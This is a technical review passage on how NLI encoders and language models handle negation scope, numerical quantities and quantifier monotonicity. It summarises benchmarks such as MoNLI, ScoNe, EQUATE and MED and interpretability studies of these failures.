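Geiger and colleagues then trained the models further on some of the negated pairs and tested them on pairs with different nouns, so a model could not succeed by memorising which nouns go with which label. BERT reached 90.0% accuracy on the test pairs and kept its accuracy on SNLI. ESIM reached 96.2%, but its SNLI accuracy fell from 87.9% to 56.9%. For BERT, at least, the original failure came from a gap in the training data rather than a limit of the network.

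They also looked for the reversal inside the trained BERT by copying internal states from one input to another. On large subsets of MoNLI, the answers changed as they would if the model stored the relation between the two nouns and reversed it when "not" was present. Reversing the relation whenever "not" appears solves MoNLI perfectly without determining the scope of the negation, because every "not" in the negated half applies to the noun that changes.

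### One negation, two negations

*ScoNe* (She et al., 2023) closed this loophole by turning each of the 1,202 negated MoNLI pairs into a set of six, with up to two negations that may or may not apply to the changed word. For example, in "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse", "not" does not apply to "horse", so changing "horse" to "racehorse" gives a neutral pair, as it would without the negation.

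The table compares four ways of answering. The first is a hypothetical model that interprets the nouns correctly but ignores all negation. The second is DeBERTa, an encoder trained here on MultiNLI and two other large NLI datasets, and the third is DeBERTa with MoNLI added to that training data. The fourth is InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, given a prompt with solved examples and a request to reason step by step. This was the best of the twelve set-ups that She and colleagues tried with InstructGPT. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

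| Negations in each sentence | Ignoring negation | DeBERTa | DeBERTa with MoNLI | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 99% |
| One, not affecting the changed word | 100% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 97% |
| Two, neither affecting it | 100% | 81.5% | 99.5% | 98% |
| Two, both affecting it | 100% | 91.0% | 8.9% | 89% |
| One, affecting it | 0% | 5.0% | 100% | 69% |
| Two, only one affecting it | 0% | 5.0% | 100% | 43% |

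DeBERTa's scores in the first column look much like those of a model that ignores negation. Its 91% on double negation doesn't show that it handles negation, since a model can ignore two negations that cancel out and still answer correctly.

After training on MoNLI, DeBERTa had learned something about scope, since it did well in the second and third rows, where a model that reversed every inference in the presence of "not" would have failed. But it had not learned that negations cancel, and its accuracy on double negation collapsed. It may have learned to reverse the inference when "not" modifies the verb next to the changed noun, regardless of any further negation such as "there is no way that". Once She and colleagues added ScoNe's own training data, DeBERTa scored 100% in all six rows. The test used new nouns in the same six sentence designs as the training data, so this result is weaker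 evidence about negation in other constructions.

InstructGPT averaged 82% but had a similar weakness, as its scores in the last two rows show. She and colleagues also wrote 74 sets of three short unfinished stories, in which a sensible ending depends on whether a negation is present and what it applies to. In one set, a student who is or is not a fan of learning math discovers that a calculus course is compulsory. InstructGPT wrote fitting endings for 92% of the stories without examples and 95% with them. Part of the difficulty therefore lay in the format, since the model could use negation and its scope in a story but did not do so reliably when labelling premises and hypotheses. The stories contain no double negation of the kind in the fourth row.

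Encoders trained on the older data still fail in this way. Tan and Blanco fine-tuned large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI, and both scored 6.0% on MoNLI's negated pairs. Their scores on ScoNe, 62.8% and 64.4%, are near the two thirds a model would get by ignoring negation. When Tan and Blanco trained such encoders on the benchmarks' own training data instead, accuracy exceeded 99% on several test sets.

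Two small Llama language models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, scored 43.5% and 48.5% on the negated MoNLI pairs when prompted. They did about as well as guessing, whereas the encoders almost always chose the wrong direction.

### Negation within a clause

MoNLI and the pairs that Hossain and colleagues wrote in 2020 mostly negate a whole clause by putting "not" next to its verb. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) collects sentences in which the negation covers less than a clause, such as "They saw not one but three dolphins", which means that they saw three. Small changes in wording can reverse the meaning. "Not even Ed approved of the plan" means that Ed did not approve, while "Not only Ed approved of the plan" means that he did.

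Truong and colleagues built NaN-NLI, a test of 258 pairs, from 48 premises in a reference grammar of English. They wrote about five hypotheses for each premise and changed as few words as they could, so that word overlap would not help a model. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, had an F1 score of 0.86 on MultiNLI's own pairs with negation, 0.68 on the MultiNLI pairs to which Hossain and colleagues had added "not", and 0.58 on NaN-NLI. The model labelled every hypothesis correctly for only 12 of the 48 premises. Most of its errors were false entailments, as one would expect from a model that relies on overlap.

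Further training on Hossain and colleagues' pairs raised the score to 0.63. The remaining errors varied widely by construction. The error rate was 56% where "not" combined with a quantifier or number, as in "not many" or "not one", 42% for phrases like "not unattractive", 7% for phrases like "not for the first time", and zero for contrasts like "not on Friday but on Saturday". These rates give only a rough ranking, because some constructions have few pairs and pairs that share a premise are not independent.

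### How language models process "not"

Most of the results so far concern encoders fine-tuned to output NLI labels. Language models predict the next token of a text, and studies of their internals mostly use unfinished sentences or questions instead of premises and hypotheses.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open-weight models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", together with the same prompts without "not". They had 162 questions in four wordings each. For every prompt they compared the model's scores for two continuations, here "frog" and "mammal":

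d = score("mammal") − score("frog")

The model gets the negated prompt right if *d* is above zero. Zhou and colleagues also measured sensitivity, the share of prompts for which *d* is higher with "not" than without it. If *d* rises from −6 without "not" to −2 with it, the negation has moved the model towards "mammal", but the model still ranks "frog" higher.

The models chose correctly on 92% to 97% of the prompts without negation but on only 45% to 58% of those with it. Their sensitivity was 95% to 98%, so they almost always responded to "not", but often too weakly to change the answer.

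To find out what was limiting accuracy on negated prompts, Zhou and colleagues disabled the attention modules in every layer from a chosen one to the last. These modules carry information from one token to another. At the end of the prompt, the affected layers could then draw information only from the current token and the first one. Accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%, and the best starting layer was always in the second half of the network. Zhou and colleagues conclude that some late attention modules take a shortcut by promoting words that often go with the negated word, as "frog" goes with "amphibian", and that this overrides a correct computation from earlier layers.

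The experiment is good evidence that such a shortcut exists, but the shortcut doesn't explain every error. About a third of the answers were still wrong after the change, and guessing between two candidates would get only 50% wrong. The gain also looks slightly larger than it would be on new prompts, because the best layer for each model was chosen on the same prompts used to measure the gain.

The earlier layers could get negation right by suppressing the concept after "not" or by constructing a representation of the alternative. Zhou and colleagues found signs of both in Llama 3.1 8B. By layer 4, the model's state at the negated phrase already showed whether a "not" came before it. Around layer 14, attention modules passed on information that favoured words fitting the negated description, such as "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". Such words appeared for more than 80%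 of the prompts, and signs of suppression for more than 30%. Both figures used the same lenient standard, which required only one fitting word among the top ten in any of nine layers, so the comparison between them is more informative than either figure alone.

### Repeating the answer

Commercial models have a related problem with open questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues took questions that models could answer and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any city but Madrid would be a good answer. Eight models still gave the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, both commercial models from 2026, though not the strongest now available.

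Hardly anyone would ask such a question, so a model may sometimes treat the "not" as a mistake. The repetition rates cannot distinguish this from a failure to process the word. When the models changed their answer, they nearly always gave another from the right category, such as a different city.

Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it. They also used some replacements more than others, and failed more often when the most common replacement was the answer they had to avoid. For example, a model that tends to fall back on "Paris" will do worse when the question is about France and "Paris" is the answer to avoid.

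Yoon and colleagues traced this to three changes in the network. Attention heads (the separate units within an attention module) that retrieve the original answer become less active, other heads strengthen the general category, and some neurons promote the favourite replacement. The same changes occur when the model fails, but they are weaker. One attention head in Gemma 3 12B normally gave about 37% of its attention to the words that identify the answer, such as "Spain". Under negation, this fell to 8.6% when the model succeeded and 17.2% when it failed.

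Yoon and colleagues mainly blame weak suppression of the original answer, but their own interventions suggest that promoting an alternative matters more. In cases where the model had repeated itself, removing what the selected heads retrieved about the original answer left 95% of the repetitions, while doubling the changes in the neurons that promote replacements left 59%. This result is closer to that of Zhou and colleagues, who found construction more important than suppression. The two studies differ over whether the model constructs a meaning that depends on the negated phrase or a habitual substitute. Zhou and colleagues' prompts often had a natural opposite, such as solid for gas, while no city is the opposite of Madrid, so both accounts may be right for their own material.

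The strongest models do much better when the task defines the negation. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) presents logic problems whose answers depend on which of four technical meanings "not" has. One common meaning is "cannot be proved from the rules". Two frontier models followed the specified meaning without error on the main test set, while the best open model scored 59% to 74%. These problems draw attention to the negation, so a model with a perfect score may still make mistakes when "not" appears in passing.

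### Negation and event matching in NLI

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, published in November, brought this kind of analysis back to NLI. They propose that language models combine two pieces of information: whether the premise and hypothesis describe the same event, and whether both affirm it or both deny it. In symbols:

r = m · p₁ · p₂

Here *m* is 1 if the events match and 0 if they don't, and *p₁* and *p₂* are 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The hypothesis is true if *r* is 1, false if it is −1 and undetermined if it is 0. For the premise "John did not visit PlaceA" and the hypothesis "John visited PlaceA", *r* is 1 · (−1) · 1 = −1, so the hypothesis is false. If the hypothesis is "John visited PlaceB" instead, *m* is 0, so *r* is 0 and the hypothesis is undetermined with or without the negation.

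Doan and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on such sentences. Three scored above 85% on every test, while the other four scored below 60% when the events differed. The researchers studied two of the successful models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, in detail. With three premises, only one of which matched the hypothesis, Qwen3-8B scored 98.9% and Phi-4 Mini scored 89.4%. Adding or removing "not" in the matching premise affected Qwen3-8B's preference between true and false 37 times as much as doing so in another premise.

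They then located a part of each model's internal state that tracks whether the two sentences agree in polarity. Copying that part from a prompt with the opposite value reversed the answer in more than 99% of cases, as long as the events matched in both prompts. The part they located using "did not" also worked for "never" and "failed to".

Sentences from MultiNLI were harder. Doan and colleagues used 155 sets of four pairs, each containing an original pair and three versions with added negation. Qwen3-8B labelled 80.2% of the pairs correctly and Phi-4 Mini 54.8%, and they got all four right in 54.8% and 18.1% of the sets, respectively. Copying the polarity information still reversed the preference between true and false in 85% to 91% of cases. Making a model treat unrelated events as matching succeeded less often, in about 65% of cases. Doan and colleagues suspect that event matching is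 the bottleneck. If so, many of the errors on these pairs come from failing to recognise that two differently worded sentences describe the same event, and more training on "not" would do little to prevent them.

The formula covers only simple events that a sentence affirms or denies as a whole. It does not represent the relation between "horse" and "racehorse", which MoNLI and ScoNe test, and it fails when the negation is in the subject. "No one visited PlaceA" makes "John visited PlaceA" false, but the formula treats "no one" and "John" as different subjects and leaves the answer undetermined.

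## Numbers and quantities

Inferences about quantities also depend on whether two sentences describe the same thing, and many require a calculation. Suppose the premise reports that a candidate in a primary has 48% of the vote with 99.6% of precincts counted, and the hypothesis is that he fails to reach 50%. The hypothesis follows because the remaining 0.4% of precincts are very unlikely to raise his share by two points. To recognize this, a model has to work out how many votes are uncounted and how much they could change his share.

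Ravichander, Naik and colleagues (2019), in *EQUATE*, collected such pairs to test how NLI models handle quantities. The pairs call for several abilities, often in combination:

- Matching what the numbers count. If insurgents killed seven soldiers and four policemen, a hypothesis about dead soldiers concerns the seven.
- Comparing values in different forms, such as "25%" and "1 in 4".
- Handling ranges and approximations. "Fewer than 10" covers every lower number, and a premise with 1,917 soldiers entails a hypothesis with "some 1900".
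- Arithmetic. If 193 of a farmer's 6,048 lambs are white and the rest are black, then 5,855 are black.
- Counting things that the text describes in words. One premise gives the ages of two suspects as 16 and 17, and the hypothesis mentions "two teen suspects".
- Recovering numbers that the text leaves out. A boat that capsizes "two more times" after a first accident has capsized three times.

Numbers are also a common source of contradictions outside test sets. Ravichander and colleagues cite a 2008 collection of contradictions from Wikipedia and Google News in which 29% came from mismatched numbers.

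### Five test sets and nine models

EQUATE consists of five test sets, three drawn from natural text and two synthetic. Of the natural sets, RTE-Quant comes from older entailment data, NewsNLI pairs sentences from CNN articles with points from their summaries, and RedditNLI pairs economics headlines posted on Reddit. The synthetic sets are the 2018 number stress test and AwpNLI, which turns school arithmetic problems into NLI pairs. For example, if Gary had 73 dollars and spent 55, it follows that he has 18 left. A false hypothesis replaces 18 with a number close to it.

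Ravichander and colleagues tested nine published models, all trained on MultiNLI. The table shows the two strongest, GPT (OpenAI's 2018 language model) and BERT, along with Q-REAS, a program the researchers wrote to calculate with quantities directly.

| Test set | Pairs | Always the commonest label | GPT (2018) | BERT | Q-REAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE-Quant | 166 | 57.8% | 68.1% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
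| NewsNLI | 968 | 50.7% | 72.2% | 72.8% | 61.1% |
| RedditNLI | 250 | 58.4% | 52.4% | 49.6% | 50.8% |
| Number stress test | 7,500 | 33.3% | 36.4% | 36.9% | 63.3% |
| AwpNLI | 722 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 42.2% | 71.5% |

Averaged over the nine models and five sets, accuracy was 0.7 points below a baseline that always gives the most common label. Results varied widely between sets. All nine models beat the baseline on NewsNLI, but none did on RedditNLI, where the best scored 55.2%. The baseline is hard to beat on RedditNLI because the set's most common label is unusually common, and training on MultiNLI gives a model no information about this. Accuracy on the two smallest sets is also uncertain by 6 to 8 points either way.

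The synthetic sets give clearer evidence, since solving them requires little besides reasoning about numbers. On AwpNLI, no model beat guessing by more than a point.

### How Q-REAS calculates

Q-REAS processes the premise "I had 3 apples but gave one to my brother" and the hypothesis "I have two apples" in four steps.

1. It extracts the quantities and records the value and unit of each, along with details such as the verb and location. The premise yields 3 apples and 1 apple, and the hypothesis yields 2 apples. The program stores values as ranges, so "fewer than 10 apples" becomes everything up to 10, and a word such as "about" widens the range by 2% in each direction.
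2. It discards combinations with incompatible units. Here everything is apples, so nothing drops out. The program uses a dictionary to match synonyms, and lists of jobs and nationalities to recognise that a policeman is a person.
3. It searches for an equation that produces the hypothesis quantity from the premise quantities, and finds 3 − 1 = 2. To keep the search manageable, a set of constraints rules out equations that are malformed or mix units in impossible ways.
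4. It assigns the label. The answer is entailment only if every quantity in the hypothesis has a justification, and here the only one does.

The answer is correct, but the constraints do not connect the subtraction with the word "gave". If the premise were "I had 3 apples and my brother gave me one", the same search would still find 3 − 1 = 2, although the speaker would have four apples. A valid equation therefore shows only that the numbers could fit together, because the program does not check whether the text describes that calculation.

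Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 of Q-REAS's errors on each test set and found that many came from language the program cannot interpret. "Two people were injured in the attack" does not entail "Two people perpetrated the attack", although the numbers and units match. In "A mortar attack killed four people and injured 80", the reader has to supply "people" after 80. The program cannot get from the ages 16 and 17 to two teenagers, because that requires recognising the numbers as ages, identifying which ages are teenage, and then counting the people. It also cannot conclude from three birds and six nests that there are three more nests than birds, since this requires combining two different units.

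These problems explain much of the pattern in the table. Q-REAS does far better than the neural models on the synthetic sets but scores 61.1% on NewsNLI, compared with BERT's 72.8%. Even its lead on the stress test calls for some caution, because Liu and colleagues' three rules score higher without comparing any numbers.

### Changing one number

BERT and GPT did well on NewsNLI, but they may not have used the numbers to do so. To test this, Ravichander and colleagues took entailed news pairs with the same quantity in both sentences and changed the quantity in the hypothesis. In one pair, the premise mentions 79 fatalities, and the altered hypothesis gives the death toll as 80. All 218 altered pairs count as contradictions. GPT's accuracy fell from 72.0% on the original pairs to 51.2% on the altered ones, while Q-REAS's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 98.1%.

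Ravichander and colleagues conclude that GPT relied on the wording rather than the numbers. If it had ignored the numbers completely, however, it would have kept answering entailment for 72% of the pairs and scored at most 28%. Neutral answers made up 42.7% of its errors on the altered pairs, so it still answered entailment for only about 28% of those pairs. It usually reacted to the change but often gave the wrong label.

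A model can react to the change without comparing 79 with 80, because the new number is also a word that the premise lacks, and lower word overlap also pushed older models towards neutral in the stress tests. The score of Q-REAS does not require much skill with numbers either, since a program that rejects every hypothesis with an unmatched number would also solve the altered set. That strategy causes errors on the original pairs, where Q-REAS rejected about a quarter of the true hypotheses.

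### Exactly five or at least five

The labels in this experiment depend on Ravichander and colleagues' assumption that a plain number means exactly that number. A number can also mean "at least that many", since someone who has 79 dollars also has 78 dollars. If "78" means "at least 78", then 79 deaths entail 78 deaths, and the pair is not a contradiction.

In ordinary usage, a number can mean either "exactly" or "at least" that many. Aly and Vlachos (2024) explain in *TabVer* that the choice depends partly on whether the number is in an upward or downward entailing position. In a plain statement like "Messi scored 5 goals", people usually understand the number as exact, which rules out 2 goals. But "Everybody who scored 2 goals received a bonus" normally covers players with 5 goals too, because a number after "everybody who" tends to mean "at least".

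Rounding adds a further difficulty. Many people would accept "Messi scored 100 goals" if he had scored 101, but fewer would accept "Messi scored 101 goals" if he had scored 100, because people don't round to 101. A scientific article would need more precision than a social media post.

Annotation rules can settle such cases, but the rules may differ between datasets. The annotators of FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset, had to reject a claim whenever a number without a modifier such as "about" did not match the evidence exactly. Aly and Vlachos added 1 to numbers in claims that three systems had correctly accepted. Their own system, which works out how each number in the claim relates to the evidence, still accepted 36% of the altered claims, while the other two accepted 58% and 63%. These are errors under the FEVEROUS rule, but some would be reasonable under a looser one.

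A model could also apply one reading of a number consistently and still disagree with the labels. Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, looked for this in BERT after training on MultiNLI. If the premise is "The team scored 3 goals" and the hypothesis is "The team scored 2 goals," the literal "at least" reading gives an entailment and the "exactly" reading gives a contradiction. A third reading also gives a contradiction. It takes "2" as "at least 2" but adds the listener's usual assumption that the speaker would have used a higher number if it were true. The second and third readings differ in some other sentences, such as negated ones.

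BERT followed none of the three consistently. It also almost never predicted that "Both flowers that bloomed died" entails that exactly two flowers bloomed. Jeretič and colleagues suspect that BERT learned a shortcut, because MultiNLI's workers may have used "exactly" especially often in neutral hypotheses. A different but sensible interpretation therefore cannot explain all of BERT's errors with numbers.

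### How language models represent numbers

Q-REAS works with 350 as a value. A language model receives it as one or more tokens, the units it splits text into, and has to learn from examples that those tokens stand for a quantity. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey published in August, traces the resulting difficulties to four causes.

- Many tokenisers build their vocabulary by merging characters that often occur together. The number 12345 might then be a single token, while 12346 becomes 123 and 46. This makes it hard to learn what each position in a number is worth.
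- A model looks up each token in a table of vectors, and nothing in the design of the table places 10 between 9 and 11. The model has to learn the order.
- To add two numbers, the model has to line up digits with the same place value. The methods that tell it where a token is in the text work less well for numbers longer than those in training.
- Ordinary text contains many small and round numbers but few long ones, and few worked examples of arithmetic.

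A well-known error is judging 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. Ni attributes this to tokenization, which splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11" and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9", inviting the model to compare 11 with 9. This explanation fits some models better than others. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one to three digits, while Qwen models and early Llama models split numbers into single digits. With single-digit tokens, comparing the first decimal digits, 1 and 9, gives the right answer.

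Tokenisation also determines what a model has to produce in one step. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, separated this effect from tokenisation's effect on the input by training small networks to add three-digit numbers. They gave some networks each number as one token and others its separate digits, and varied the form of the answer independently. All numbers were written in reverse, units first, so that a network could work out each digit of the answer without knowing the later ones.

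The table gives the average accuracy of the five best saved versions of each type. The last column shows which digits of the answer the researchers could read from the network's internal state just before it began to answer.

| Numbers in the question | Answer | Accuracy | Digits available before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate digits | Separate digits | 100% | Units |
| One token | Separate digits | 98.6% | Units |
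| Separate digits | One token | 98.9% | All three |
| One token | One token | 85.3% | All three |

Networks that had to produce the whole answer at once had computed all three digits in advance, while the others had computed only the first. Baeumel and colleagues also found that training was faster and more reliable when the answer had separate digits, whichever form the question took. They conclude that the form of the answer causes the differences in performance, but the accuracies only partly support this. Among networks that answered in one token, splitting the numbers in the question raised accuracy from 85.3% to 98.9%, so the form of the question mattered too.

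An NLI model outputs just a label, so the form of a numerical answer can affect it only through its earlier training. But comparisons between language models need caution, because two models with different tokenisers have been trained on different tasks. Baeumel and colleagues checked 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that 69% compared such models without mentioning the difference.

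### Information that models fail to use

Models often encode more accurate information about numbers than their answers suggest, so poor representations cannot be the whole explanation. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models answered 50% to 70% correctly, where guessing would give 50%, but made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation.

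Yuchi and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state while it processed the question. The classifier identified the larger number in 94% to 99% of cases, yet the models did not use this easily extracted information to answer correctly. Two of them almost always chose the second number. After fine-tuning on such comparisons, the average score rose from 57% to 92%, which suggests that most of the errors came from a lack of suitable training. The larger GPT-4.1 scored 94% without this fine-tuning and made more mistakes when the numbers were close.

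Units allow another kind of shortcut. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters to compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. The correct answer depends on the margin

M = log(n₁) − log(n₂) + log(u₁) − log(u₂)

where *n* is the number and *u* is the size of the unit. The first quantity is larger if M is above zero. With base-10 logarithms and sizes in metres, the margin here is log(110) − log(1.2) + log(0.01) − log(1), or about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

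The models did well when one quantity was much larger and badly when the two were close. Their preferences looked like a weighted sum of two rough cues, one for which number is larger and one for which unit is larger. With 110 cm and 1.2 m, the cues conflict, and a rough sum can easily give the wrong answer. For comparisons of metric lengths with a margin within 0.2 of zero, the two cues explained 76% of the variation in one model's preferences, while the margin itself explained 2%. The 2% figure would be low in any case, because the margin hardly varies among these pairs.

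Sasaki and colleagues obtained better evidence by replacing parts of the model's internal state with the corresponding parts from other questions. Replacing parts that tracked the two cues steered the answers more reliably than replacing parts that tracked the converted quantities. The study covers only short answers, not cases where a model writes out the conversion first.

### Benchmarks and models of 2024 to 2026

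Several benchmarks test such basic abilities separately from general mathematical reasoning. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 41 combinations of a task, such as addition or finding the larger number, and a notation, such as decimals or fractions. The models had to answer without tools or written steps. GPT-4o added the shortest whole numbers almost perfectly but got only about 15% of the longest right. On fractions and scientific notation, average accuracy was below 20% even for the shortest numbers.

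Fine-tuning helped on many of the tasks. But when Yang and colleagues changed the tokeniser, the number format or the handling of positions in a pretrained model, the model did worse than after ordinary fine-tuning. Such changes seem to disturb what the model has already learned.

*Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced NumericBench, which places numbers in long lists and in tables of stock prices and weather data. One question asks for the position of the smallest number between positions 20 and 80 of a list. DeepSeek-V3 answered 27% of comparison questions about lists correctly, where guessing would give 12.5%. A low score may have little to do with comparing values, since the model also has to track positions, and the stock and weather questions come with about 27,000 tokens of data.

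A third benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, changes the numbers in school word problems but keeps the method of solution. Ni reports that this change alone caused notable drops in accuracy in 2024, and that adding irrelevant information lowered some models' scores by up to 65%.

Ni ran all three benchmarks on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, which newer models have since replaced. Ni tested Gemini twice, once with minimal written reasoning and once with extended written reasoning. In the table, "long numbers" are longer than those the survey treats as familiar.

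| Model | Number Cookbook, familiar lengths | Number Cookbook, long numbers | NumericBench, number lists | GSM-Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% | 98.3% | 96.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% | 33.9% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% | 66.3% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3, extended reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% | 69.2% | 78.2% |

These models were still clearly weak on long numbers when they wrote out little or no reasoning. Extended reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on long numbers by almost 22 points. The gain was about 29 points for arithmetic and work with digits, but only 9 for tasks such as comparing numbers or converting between formats. Extended reasoning also used 21 times as many tokens, and accuracy on numbers of familiar length fell by 6 points.

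Ni argues that written reasoning gives a model working memory for a calculation but cannot repair how a number was encoded as input. That may be too strict, because a model can write the number out digit by digit and then work from those digits.

The other two columns are harder to interpret. It is unlikely that Gemini 3 could solve only a quarter of the school problems in GSM-Symbolic, and Claude scored higher, at 85.5%, on a version with an extra clause in each problem. Some of these figures probably reflect the answer format or how the test extracted answers, so they are weak evidence that the models could not handle the numbers.

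Calculation tools remove the arithmetic problem more completely. If a model writes a short program and a computer runs it, the result is exact however long the numbers are. For NLI, this would replace the part of Q-REAS that solves equations, but the model would still have to choose the right quantities, convert the units and set up a calculation that matches the text. For example, it would have to infer from "gave" that 1 should be subtracted from 3. It would also have to determine whether "two apples" means exactly two, which no calculation can settle.

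## Quantifiers, word order and nested structure

"Every child met some teacher" and "Some child met every teacher" contain the same five words, but neither sentence entails the other. Meaning is compositional, so it depends on how words combine as well as on which words occur. A bag-of-words model treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words, so it represents both sentences identically.

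Quantifiers are harder to handle than "not" because each one governs two parts of the sentence and can affect them differently.

### Calculating the direction of an inference

A quantifier expresses a relation between two sets. In "Every person bought a movie ticket", the noun supplies set A (people) and the verb phrase supplies set B (everyone who bought a movie ticket). The sentence is true if every member of A is also in B. Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard (2022), in *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks*, define eleven kinds of quantifier in this way. The table combines some of these definitions with the directions of entailment that Yanaka and colleagues list.

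| Quantifier | True if | Noun (A) | Verb phrase (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| every, all | all of A is in B | downward | upward |
| some, a | at least one member of A is in B | upward | upward |
| no | no member of A is in B | downward | downward |
| most | more than half of A is in B | neither | upward |
| exactly three | three members of A are in B | neither | neither |

"Every A is B" means that all of A is inside B. This remains true when A shrinks or B grows, so "every" is downward entailing for the noun and upward entailing for the verb phrase. "Most" has no direction for the noun. If six of ten students passed and the four who failed are the only new students, then most students passed but most new students did not.

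Linguists call the direction of a position its polarity. For "Every person bought a movie ticket", the calculation takes four steps.

1. Write + for upward, − for downward and 0 for neither.
2. "Every" gives a − to its noun, "person", and a + to its verb phrase, "bought a movie ticket".
3. Inside the verb phrase, "a" gives a + to "movie ticket".
4. Multiply the signs that apply to each phrase. "Movie ticket" has a + from "every" and a + from "a", so its polarity is +.

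"Person" can therefore become more specific and "movie ticket" more general, so the sentence entails "Every young person bought a ticket".

Putting "not" in front of the sentence multiplies every sign by −.

| Phrase | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| person | − | (−) · (−) = + |
| bought a movie ticket | + | (−) · (+) = − |
| movie ticket | (+) · (+) = + | (−) · (+) · (+) = − |

The valid inference now runs the other way, from "Not every young person bought a ticket" to "Not every person bought a movie ticket". Words such as "if", "without", "deny" and "hardly" also contribute a −. To do this calculation, a model has to recognise these operators and work out from the sentence structure which phrases each one governs.

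### MED: upward and downward inferences

Yanaka and colleagues built the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED) to test this ability. Most of its pairs come from a procedure that gives workers less freedom than SNLI's.

1. A program parsed a collection of sentences and calculated the polarity of their phrases.
2. Workers saw a sentence with one phrase underlined and replaced that phrase with more specific ones.
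3. The polarity determined the label: entailment for downward positions and non-entailment for upward ones.
4. Three workers judged each pair, and the researchers kept it only if all three agreed with the calculated label.
5. Where possible, the researchers also swapped premise and hypothesis to get a pair with the opposite label.

This gave 4,068 pairs. Another 1,314 came from linguistics publications and two older test sets. Of the 5,382 pairs in total, 1,820 test upward inferences, 3,270 test downward ones, and 292 involve positions with no direction.

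BERT, trained on MultiNLI, scored 82.7% on the upward pairs and 22.8% on the downward ones. Guessing between the two labels would give 50%. KIM, a model that uses a database of word relations, scored 78.8% and 30.3%, so extra knowledge of words did not solve the problem. The labels could not be predicted from the hypotheses alone either, since a BERT trained without premises scored 24.4% on the whole set.

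BERT's scores could come from either fault in the French dinner example, model A's reliance on overlap or model B's treatment of every position as upward entailing. The two models would give the same answer on most MED pairs, because making a phrase more general usually means deleting words, as when "movie ticket" becomes "ticket".

With "or", an upward inference can lead to a longer sentence, as when "Every man sang" entails "Every man sang or danced". Model A would reject this inference and model B would accept it. BERT behaved like model A on pairs with "or", getting only 4.2% of the 96 upward pairs right but 80.4% of the 138 downward pairs, where the shorter sentence is usually the one entailed.

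Overlap cannot explain the whole gap between upward and downward inferences, however. Some pairs replace a word with a broader or narrower one, such as "music" with "rock 'n' roll", which leaves the overlap much the same in either direction. On pairs that require this kind of word knowledge, BERT still scored 81.0% on upward inferences and 46.1% on downward ones. It seems to have relied on overlap and also had trouble with downward inferences themselves.

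The training data contained few examples that could have taught BERT otherwise. MultiNLI's training set has about 1,700 pairs with "no" or "never" in both sentences, but Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences in the entire set. In one of them, "No racin' on the Range" implies that horse racing is banned there. Adding generated examples from the HELP dataset considerably raises the score on downward inferences.

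Downward quantifiers do not appear to be inherently difficult for networks. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) describes networks that learn the meaning of individual quantifiers from examples. Quantifiers are easier to learn the more consistently they follow one direction, and those that follow neither, such as "at least 6 or at most 2", are harder. This may help to explain a pattern across human languages. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) discusses the hypothesis that all simple determiners either have a direction or combine meanings that do.

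Studies disagree about how much pretrained models know about polarity before NLI training. *Probing Linguistic Information For Logical Inference In Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) trained small classifiers to read linguistic properties from the internal states of five models. They recovered much about syntax and word meaning but little about polarity. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), however, found that language models use a general notion of direction to predict where "any" and "ever" can occur. These words are acceptable in downward positions, as in "Mary didn't write any papers", but not in "Mary wrote any papers".

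The two results are compatible because a model can learn where "any" fits by repeatedly predicting it in ordinary text, without computing a polarity for every phrase or using polarity to judge an inference.

### "Few" and "a few"

"Few" is downward entailing for the verb phrase, while "a few" is upward entailing. For example, "Few of the books had typical or marginal readers" entails "Few of the books had some typical readers." The inference fails with "a few" in both sentences, because all the readers may have been marginal.

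All the models that Yanaka and colleagues tested gave wrong answers on the same 394 MED pairs, and 148 of these were downward inferences with "few". The researchers changed "few" to "a few" in one version of these pairs and deleted it in another. Both changes make the inferences upward and so reverse the correct answers, but BERT gave the same answers as before. Its answers to the new versions were therefore right, but for reasons unrelated to "few". The test covers only pairs that every model had already failed, so BERT may still distinguish "few" from "a few" in other pairs.

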